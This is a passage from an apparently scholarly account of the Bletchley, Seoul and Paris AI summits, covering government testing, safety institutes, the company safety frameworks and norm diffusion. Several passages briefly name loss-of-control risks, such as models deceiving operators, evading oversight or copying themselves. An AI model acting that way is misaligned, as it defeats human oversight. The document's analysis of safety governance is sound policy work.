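The second day's session produced a separate document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries and the EU joined it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. So did Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

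In this document the governments "recognise their increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries. The evaluations should take place before and after release and look for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. The governments also plan, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own testing capacity. They intend to share results with other countries where a company will deploy the model, when they can do so safely.

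The testing document went well beyond the declaration because it gave governments a specific job. In a press release, the UK government presented it as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models "solely with the companies". But ministers described it in stronger terms than the text supports. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In the testing document itself, governments mostly "plan" and "recognise". It does not require companies to hand over models, and it sets no consequence for a model that fails.

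The testing arrangement did not include 18 of the declaration's 28 countries, among them China, India, Brazil and all three African signatories. There was a practical case for a small group, since testing whether a model can help with weapons requires secret knowledge that governments share only with close partners, and the companies taking part came from countries in the group. But the arrangement did not cover any Chinese models. China had agreed that frontier AI could be catastrophic, but not that foreign or domestic officials should test for the danger.

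### The institutes and the scientific report

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute grew out of Hogarth's taskforce and kept Hogarth as chair. The taskforce's original job of finding uses for AI in public services went back to the science and technology department, so the new body could concentrate on safety. It would test models, do research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

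Its first tests would cover four areas:

- Help with harmful acts, such as cybercrime or the acquisition of weapons.
- Effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to privacy.
- The strength of the safeguards that developers build into their models.
- Abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself.

According to its founding paper, the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Its access to models depended on the companies' consent. But ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. That promise and a permanent staff of specialists gave the norm a base within government, where managing catastrophic AI risks could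 become routine work.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American counterpart to the British institute on 1 November. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with a long record in technical standards. The institute would develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers places to evaluate new risks, and work with similar institutes in allied countries. CSIS saw the two institutes as complementary, with the American one aimed at carrying out policy and the British one at research. Several other countries had copied the model by the following year, when Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) judged such institutes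 the most concrete result of the process. The British and American institutes both later changed their names.

Every country present, including China and the others outside the testing group, backed a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain asked Bengio to lead the writing and had its new institute provide the secretariat, while the participating countries would nominate members of an advisory panel. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which governments establish what scientists agree on. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. This probably helped it win wide support, since a government could endorse it without knowing what it would later have to do about the findings. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit.

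### The American order and the "full spectrum" of risk

On 30 October, two days before the summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order placed duties on companies, which nothing agreed at Bletchley did.

The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These are much the same dangers as in the declaration, described more precisely.

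Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to require developers of such models to report regularly on their training plans and how they protected them, on who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and how they secured them, and on the results of safety tests. Until officials wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The government could therefore learn about a dangerous model before its release, but the reporting rules gave it no power to stop one.

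Biden based these duties on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, so he could impose them quickly without waiting for Congress. This also made them easy to undo, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Most of the order concerned other subjects. Safety and security come first among its eight guiding principles, but the rest include competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Harris argued more sharply that AI safety had to address the "full spectrum" of risk in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, during the first day of the Bletchley meetings (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She agreed that AI-made bioweapons and huge cyberattacks were profound threats that demanded global action. She then described an old man who loses his health cover because of a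 faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her other examples included a father wrongly jailed after a biased facial-recognition match.

Harris's speech was a deliberate attempt to broaden the meaning of AI safety. A White House official told reporters that one of its goals was "Defining AI Safety", according to a press-pool report kept by The American Presidency Project (2023). In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, though, the dispute was over the norm's application, because Harris accepted the duty to manage catastrophic risk and wanted governments to take on other duties as well. The British had not ignored those other duties, since their institute would study bias and manipulation. The danger for the norm was that once "AI safety" covered everything from pandemics to insurance decisions, a government could claim to be working on safety while doing nothing about the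 most extreme risks.

The sponsors also disagreed about legislation. Harris warned that without regulation some technology companies put profit before public safety. She called the voluntary commitments of July "an initial step" and asked for legislation. Sunak preferred to understand the technology before legislating. Both governments also presented themselves as the leader. Harris said that American domestic policies should serve "as a model for global policy", while Britain was hosting the summit partly to claim that role.

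### How much had emerged

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the declaration the "first ever international statement" about the nature of all these risks. The claim is fair if it means a statement about frontier AI by governments as different as those of the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. The G7 had published a code of conduct on 30 October, but it was addressed to developers and came only from liberal democracies. At Bletchley, governments from very different political systems described a catastrophic danger as something that states should handle together. Campaigners could now ask any of them what it had done about a risk it had acknowledged in writing. Finnemore and Sikkink expect norm entrepreneurs to need state support and organisations to work through, and this norm's entrepreneurs had now gained both.

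It is harder to judge how deeply the signatories believed in the norm, because signing required so little of them. Three actions required more, and all came from Britain and the United States, the two governments that had done most to promote the norm. Sunak invited China despite opposition within his party, Britain promised its institute years of funding, and Biden imposed reporting duties on powerful American companies. The EU was also writing binding rules, but it had begun its AI Act well before frontier AI became an international cause. For most of the other signatories, November 2023 is evidence of little more than a willingness to attend.

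Critics also objected to the choice of participants. Chatham House described those from civil society as "a select group", and the hosts had picked everyone who took part in the first day's discussions. Sunak ended the summit with an onstage conversation with Musk, and Kinnard reported that neither took questions from journalists there. The hosts replied that a two-day discussion had to be small to be useful and that they had listened to others beforehand. They held four official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and Sunak's representative for the summit, Matt Clifford, each answered questions on social media. In a statement to the UK Parliament on 9 November, the government reported collecting feedback from "hundreds of UK stakeholders".

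The reply is only partly convincing. The four events took place between 11 and 25 October, after the government had published the summit's scope, so participants could comment on the agenda but had little chance to change it. Consultation in Britain did nothing for people in countries where AI companies sell their products but do not build them. The hosts addressed some of those countries' concerns by announcing an £80 million programme for AI in Africa with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others. The declaration itself went no further than welcoming policies that could help developing countries build their own capacity.

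The declaration was non-binding. Kinnard wrote of "arguably modest achievements" and noted that binding regulation had never been among the summit's goals. Sunak argued that governments could not work together on risks until they understood them in the same way. That was reasonable for a first meeting, particularly with China present, and a demand for binding rules might well have left Britain with fewer signatures. But the same argument could be used to postpone binding rules indefinitely, because the signatories did not agree how much understanding would be enough or what they would do once they had it.

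Participants discussed stronger measures. According to the UK government's summary, several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some suggested that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, and require it to pass "gates" before release. Others wanted officials to test models early in training, when a developer could still change course. The summit adopted none of these ideas, but participants agreed to return to them at the next two summits, which South Korea and France had offered to host.

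## Seoul, May 2024: company commitments and the question of a cascade

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes a "mini summit" with lower attendance and somewhat less press coverage than Bletchley. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, from Britain's Institute for the Future of Work, reports that companies sent legal representatives instead of chief executives.

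The summit produced four texts. Commentators often treat them as one "Seoul Declaration", but different parties signed them:

- Seoul Declaration, 21 May: the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union.
- Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science, 21 May, an annex to the declaration: the same ten countries and the EU.
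- Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May: 16 companies. The British and South Korean governments announced these commitments but did not sign them.
- Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May: ministers from 27 countries, and the EU.

### What the governments signed

The ten countries behind the leaders' declaration were the same ten that had joined the testing document at Bletchley. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) is the vaguest of the four texts. It mentions a "broad range of risks" without naming any danger specific to frontier models. It also supports the creation of AI safety institutes and notes the companies' commitments. Much of the rest concerns digital divides, sustainable development and cooperation with other international bodies.

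In the more practical annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same leaders announce a "shared ambition" to build an international network for safety research. Steps toward this "may include" exchanging tests and data sets, monitoring incidents, and sharing information about the abilities and risks of particular models. The leaders do not promise any of this outright, but a network of institutes did follow within the year.

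The ministers came closest to stating the catastrophic-risk norm. In the last part of the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognise "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. At Bletchley, governments had resolved only to act "as appropriate". The ministers also describe two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. None of the four Seoul texts uses "catastrophic", and "severe" takes its place. The content is no weaker for the milder word, because the ministers were more precise than the Bletchley signatories about what could go wrong.

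The ministers' main new plan in Seoul was to identify risk thresholds together with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. A threshold is a level of risk, or of some dangerous ability, that nobody should accept without extra safeguards. A government might decide, for example, that a model crosses the threshold once it can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The Bletchley Declaration had set no thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* overstated the plan, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", much as ministers had overstated the testing document six months earlier. The governments had agreed only to try to identify thresholds, and until they did, each company would set its own.

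China did not sign any of the state texts. Its absence from the leaders' declaration is uninformative because, according to CSIS, the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Its absence from the ministerial statement is more informative, since Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussion of safety, as the UK government acknowledged. Brookings could not find a clear reason and suggested that Beijing may have been reluctant to endorse arrangements that it considered Western-centric. If so, China objected to who was writing the rules and could still have accepted a duty to manage the risk. China had not abandoned the summits either. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues point out in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that President Xi and President Macron issued a joint declaration on AI governance that same month and confirmed that China would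 attend the Paris summit.

Two other Bletchley signatories, Brazil and Ireland, are also missing from the ministerial statement, though the EU's signature partly makes up for Ireland's absence. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

### What the companies promised

The 16 companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Most are American, but G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. The full text, as archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what each company would do:

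1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It would explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples and monitor how close its models came.
3. Describe the mitigations that would keep risks within those thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft.
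4. Set out in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold. It could continue only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the line. If no mitigation could achieve that, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit, give staff the responsibility and resources to carry it out, and report publicly on progress.

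The fourth item was the most demanding promise made in Seoul. It addressed Ee and O'Brien's complaint that the White House commitments did not connect test results to release decisions. The Seoul commitments also revived part of the March 2023 open letter in a form that companies could accept. A company would stop only if its own tests showed an intolerable risk that it could not reduce, and it would not have to wait for its rivals to stop too.

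Under the commitments, each company chooses its own risk thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its mitigations are good enough. Its home government contributes to the thresholds only "as appropriate". The text offers some protection against evasion, since thresholds must be specific enough for someone to check whether a model has crossed them, and they should fit the international agreements that the company's home government has joined. A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may withhold information that is dangerous or commercially sensitive, but it should still share the details with trusted bodies such as its government. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

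Brookings judged the Seoul commitments less specific than the White House ones on matters such as testing and the labelling of AI-generated content, which the Seoul text covers in one long sentence. But it considered the thresholds a real advance that could lead to a common international approach. The Seoul text also removed an ambiguity in the Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI. It compares frontier models with "the most advanced models" rather than "today's most advanced models", so the category clearly changes as the technology does.

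The commitments required little new work from the leading developers at first. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed frontier AI safety policies. The summit extended the practice these three companies had started to 13 others.

### Who met the deadline

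The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, as MLex (2025) reported, four more companies had accepted the commitments: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. That made twenty. A copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from March 2025 gives their positions a few weeks after the deadline:

- Framework published: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI (whose version was a draft), along with Magic and Nvidia.
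- Related document only: IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.
- Nothing published: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, along with 01.AI and MiniMax.

Ten of the original 16 had therefore published something that METR counted as a framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, was stricter because it graded the contents. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reports that the group's tracker rated six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short. The Midas Project (2025) named Meta and xAI among those that had not met every part of the promise, although both had published documents. These grades depend on one campaign group's reading of the commitments.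 By both counts, about a third of the original signatories had no adequate framework nine months after promising one.

None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework, and neither had Mistral, the leading developer in France, which hosted the summit that served as the deadline. METR also points to a separate set of Chinese commitments that mirrors the Seoul ones, which makes the Chinese case less clear-cut. In December 2025 METR still listed the same six companies as having published no framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve companies with frameworks in early 2026.

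So the deadline influenced only the companies that were inclined to comply. The summit still deserves credit for some of the new frameworks. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, argue that regular meetings were essential for turning discussion into firm commitments. A company also had an obvious reason to finish its framework before facing the same governments again. The paper's co-authors include Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind, who had a stake in the summit process, but the timing of the frameworks supports their argument.

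### How the frameworks changed

A promise to stop at a threshold has little practical effect until a model gets close to it. By 2026 models were getting close, and Anthropic rewrote its framework, which had been the first of its kind when it was published in September 2023.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards that had to be in place before a model reached each level of dangerous ability. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. The policy always contained an escape clause. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version, from October 2024, extended this to any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

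Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pause commitment. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research. It turned some of its obligations into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to resist theft by hostile states. It kept the protections already in place and promised risk reports every three to six months, along with a public list of nonbinding safety goals. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

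Anthropic also made the change because a threshold that triggers expensive safeguards gives a company a motive to decide that its model has not crossed it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. The Seoul commitments also depend on companies making this kind of judgement.

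Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to view it more favourably, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without the added reporting. Their argument is a reasonable defence of one company's candour, but the new policy is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic promised in Seoul. Signatories may change how they meet the commitments if they explain why, and Anthropic explained itself at length. However, the promise not to develop or deploy above the threshold is itself one of the commitments, and it contains no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic had in effect concluded that one company's voluntary promise could not solve a problem that involves all the companies, which is an argument for action by states.

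OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and revised it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as having stronger requirements for reducing risk sufficiently. In August 2026, after testing an upcoming model called Astra, OpenAI warned publicly in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, the framework's most serious level. Despite any weaknesses of self-assessment, OpenAI did what the Seoul text called for by checking its model against a threshold it had set in advance and telling outsiders the result.

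By then the frameworks were no longer purely voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed all twelve, notes that legislators were using them as a source and reference. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. Anthropic kept revising its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* listed as version 3.4 in November 2026.

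### Innovation and inclusion join the agenda

The summit's name dropped the word "safety", and the leaders' session was titled "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Yoon told the leaders that the summit would expand the discussion to innovation and inclusivity. The leaders then declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be "inter-related goals".

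Innovation here meant supporting research, start-ups and the use of AI in public services and industry. South Korea had its own interests in this part of the agenda. Its science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, promised to share the country's experience with low-power AI chips, and the ministers encouraged their use. Inclusivity meant sharing the benefits of AI more equally, particularly with developing countries, and taking account of different languages and cultures. This partly answered complaints that Bletchley had been too narrow.

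Safety still came first in the ministerial statement, with six paragraphs against four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Nearly all the follow-up work was also on safety. Brookings observed that the governments said little about next steps on innovation and inclusivity, and thought the summits' success would depend on whether they could stay focused on safety. CSIS acknowledged "some merit" in the criticism that extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. Other international bodies already discussed innovation and development, but none concentrated on frontier AI.

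The Seoul summit broadened what a government could present as a contribution. Nobody there disputed the catastrophic-risk norm, so this was not contestation in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's sense. The ministers began their section on safety by calling it imperative to guard against the "full spectrum of AI risks", the phrase Harris had used in London the previous November. At Bletchley, a minister with nothing to report on frontier risks had little else to talk about, but in Seoul that minister could describe a training programme or a chip factory and still be on topic. Safety had become one of three goals, and CSIS, citing French officials, was already reporting that it would be one of five in Paris.

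### Was this a cascade?

Between November 2023 and May 2024, the norm went from a British initiative to the subject of statements signed by ministers from every inhabited continent. Finnemore and Sikkink's model offers several ways to check whether this was a cascade.

Far too few countries signed for this to be a cascade. The 28 Bletchley signatories make up 14.5% of UN members, and a third would be about 64 countries. Adding Mexico and New Zealand brings the total to 30, or 15.5%. Even a generous count, which treats the EU's signature as covering the 21 member states that did not sign at Bletchley themselves, gives only 51. The trend is stronger evidence against a cascade than the total. Adoption speeds up in a cascade, but 28 countries signed the first statement and 27 signed the second.

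This test is limited because the hosts used the same invitation list both times, so the number of signatures reflects how many governments were invited as much as the norm's appeal. Peru and Vietnam, for example, had no opportunity to sign in Seoul. The one-third figure is also a rough observation from campaigns that were open to everyone. These limits undercut the evidence against a cascade, but they are not evidence for one. Someone arguing for a cascade could cite the resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that the UN General Assembly had recently adopted by consensus, which the Seoul leaders' declaration said had strengthened the global understanding that AI needs safeguards. But that resolution concerns AI's contribution to sustainable development, and agreeing that AI needs safeguards is much closer to the older ethics principles than to a duty to manage catastrophic risk.

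The participation of critical states is better evidence for the claim. The United States, Britain and France signed all three state texts. China had signed at Bletchley and attended in Seoul, and Brookings thought Beijing had probably let Zhipu join the company commitments to see what would happen when a Chinese firm signed something the government would not. Few new norms have had this much support from powerful countries so early.

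A norm can sometimes spread without great-power support. Petrova argues that the bans on land mines and cluster munitions spread partly because great powers opposed them, which campaigners and leading smaller states used to build momentum. It is hard to see how that could work for a norm about frontier developers, nearly all of which are in the United States and China. By May 2024, one of those two countries firmly supported the norm and the other supported it only in part.

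The safety institutes are better evidence of imitation than the joint statements, because governments that sign the same text on the same day are not visibly copying one another. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had joined Britain and the United States in announcing institutes, and the EU had suggested that its new AI Office would do the same job. According to Brookings, Singapore and France had followed by the autumn. The hosts also applied some peer pressure by asking a few participants in the leaders' session to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. This quick spread looks a good deal like the early part of a cascade, in which governments adopt a model because governments they respect have adopted it. But the model had hardly begun to spread beyond the group of ten that signed the leaders' declaration. Every one of these countries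 belonged to that group, and most were American allies.

Companies imitated one another more than states did. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and two competitors had similar policies before the Seoul summit. Twelve companies had them by March 2025, and the number did not grow after that. Williams and Freund write that many of these policies were modelled on Anthropic's. The norm concerns states, however, so this is evidence only that governments could get companies to act by asking.

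The case for a cascade is weakest when judged by what governments spent or risked to support the norm. In Seoul, they agreed to plans and ambitions, and the only promise that could have stopped a dangerous model came from companies. Setting up an institute is the best evidence of serious intent because it takes money and skilled staff, but only a handful of countries had announced one by the end of the summit. Governments also did little in public when the Bletchley arrangements went wrong. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from late April that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and did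 not criticise the companies that had reportedly broken their promise.

The evidence fits a norm late in its emergence, with powerful sponsors and its first organisations, better than it fits a cascade. This was fast progress by historical standards, only six months after Bletchley. But the norm was still vulnerable to changes of government, because other states were not yet putting much pressure on new governments to keep their predecessors' positions. Britain changed government in July 2024, and Brookings found the incoming Labour ministers supportive. In the United States, the Republican platform for that November's election called for the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI.

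## Paris, February 2025: the turn to opportunity and the two missing signatures

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. It was much bigger than the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, and more countries signed its closing statement than had signed any earlier summit text. But the statement contains almost nothing about frontier AI, and the two governments that had done the most to promote the catastrophic-risk norm, the United States and Britain, did not sign it.

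### From safety to action

French officials had settled on a new name, the AI Action Summit, by July 2024. In Audioboom's *Anne Bouverot, President Macron's Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (2024), the envoy in charge of the event said she wanted it to go beyond the "commitments" of earlier summits. Dennis and colleagues list the programme's five themes as public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The safety work begun at Bletchley and Seoul became part of the "trust" theme. Safety had been nearly the whole agenda at Bletchley in 2023 and one of three goals in Seoul.

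French officials were already describing five themes in May 2024. The redesign therefore had little to do with Donald Trump's election that November, or with the Chinese company DeepSeek's release in January 2025 of a cheap model that seemed to rival the best American ones.

The Paris summit had a broader agenda than Bletchley and drew far more people. Bletchley had about 150 participants, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports more than 1,000 in Paris, from over 100 countries, and around 100 side events over about ten days. Five days before the opening, Bouverot told French legislators that she wanted to make AI more concrete by showing its uses in health, industry, climate and education, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). The summit also had "a clear economic objective", to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

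The announcements matched that objective. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, told investors on the first evening that French and foreign companies had confirmed €109 billion of private investment in France. He thought this was comparable, relative to the size of the economy, to recent American plans, including Stargate, a $500 billion private data-centre programme. He offered investors 35 sites and plentiful nuclear electricity, and promised to approve projects with the speed France had shown in restoring Notre-Dame.

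The next day the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Of this, €150 billion was private money, which CSIS traces to a pledge by more than 60 European companies and investors, and €50 billion was public. Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, later told legislators that €20 billion of it would pay for giant plants to train very large models (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025).

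None of this conflicts with the norm in principle, because a government can pay for data centres and also test the models trained in them. But while Britain in 2023 had wanted to be the place where governments examined frontier models, France in 2025 wanted to attract the companies that built them. This gave it a reason not to dwell on the possibility that those models could cause a catastrophe.

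### Safety at the edge of the programme

The full version of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley was due in Paris, as were the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Bengio and about 100 other experts had published the report, now called the International AI Safety Report, shortly before the summit.

Neither received much attention in the Grand Palais. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussion of the report in a back room. Participants hastily organised their own presentations on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, also published by RUSI and written by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, adds that the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had made the Seoul commitments.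 Banners in the main hall advertised "AI Science, not Science Fiction". CSIS observed that many companies had met their commitments but none presented its framework at the event. Companies used the stage to show new products instead.

Dennis and colleagues had suggested in January that locking in earlier promises might be more important than making stronger ones. They wanted progress reports on the company frameworks, the scientific report and the network of safety institutes. The summit failed by that standard, which mattered in practice because several companies had missed the Seoul deadline. The summit was that deadline, so it was the natural place for governments to ask them why. The peer pressure that Finnemore and Sikkink describe requires an occasion for such questions, which the hosts did not provide.

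Participants in the side events still actively discussed catastrophic risk. CSIS describes sessions on loss of human control and a "lively" parallel summit of academics, civil society groups and safety institutes, and says Bengio appeared everywhere. Discussion of catastrophic risk had moved back towards the specialists who had brought it to governments two years earlier.

### What the statement contains

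The official title is *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The English text, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of signatories, has six numbered paragraphs. In the third, the signatories set out their priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- keeping AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
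- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- using AI in ways that improve work and labour markets;
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet";
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

Nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform to support public-interest AI. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

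The fifth paragraph covers safety in three sentences. The signatories state that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits in international cooperation on AI safety, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

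That is the only place in the statement where the word "risk" appears. At Bletchley, governments had focused on biotechnology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and mentioned disinformation as an additional problem. Of these, the Paris signatories kept only disinformation. They do not mention frontier models, weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, model testing, the safety institutes or the International AI Safety Report. They also do not mention risk thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop proposals on them in time for Paris. Even the list of upcoming meetings in the last paragraph omits the next summit in the series.

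eTrade for all, which published a commentary in favour of the French approach, reads the verb "note" as diplomatic language that falls "just short of ignoring" the commitments. It also points out that the organisers called the document a statement, a more modest title than the "declarations" of the earlier summits. This reading is fair, though "commend" is warmer and nothing in the text withdraws what governments had said before. A signatory could still hold every view in the Bletchley Declaration, but signing the statement did not require it to repeat them.

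### Who signed

Reports differ on the number of signatories. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* refers to 60 countries, while AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives 61, citing the French presidency. CSIS counts 61 "countries and regional blocs".

The French government's list, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), has 60 entries: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Canadian list is identical. The correct description is therefore "60 signatories", not "60 countries". An English press release, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), added to the confusion. It has 73 numbered entries because it includes bodies such as UNESCO, Sciences Po and the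 AI company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it names only 57 countries. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that French officials said on the day that more countries might still join, so timing may explain some of the variation.

All 27 EU members signed, along with 31 other countries, including China, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa. Of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley, 22 also signed in Paris. The six that did not were the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several countries from the Bletchley process refused, but the lists show only who signed, and a country may also be missing because nobody with the authority to sign was there.

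The signatories, excluding the Vatican, which is not a UN member, make up 29.5% of the UN's membership. That is about twice the Bletchley share and close to the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a tipping point, but it should not count towards this norm, which nearly disappeared from the text. The most likely reason for the increase is that France invited far more governments and asked nothing difficult of them.

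China's signature should be read with the same caution. China had not signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which described severe risks in detail, but it signed the Paris statement, which described none. Signing shows that it wanted to remain in the summit process, and perhaps that it liked a document that gave the United Nations and developing countries a prominent role. There is better evidence of Chinese interest in frontier risk outside the statement. Chinese experts in Paris called for cooperation on reducing AI risk, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, and CSIS notes that China announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute.

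India had signed at Bletchley and in Seoul. As co-chair in Paris, it shared responsibility for an agenda focused on access and development, and it was expected to host the next summit.

### The American refusal

American policy began to change three weeks before the summit. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI along with dozens of other Biden orders. This ended the reporting rules for developers of the most powerful models. No sponsor of the norm had placed a heavier duty on companies, except the EU through its AI Act.

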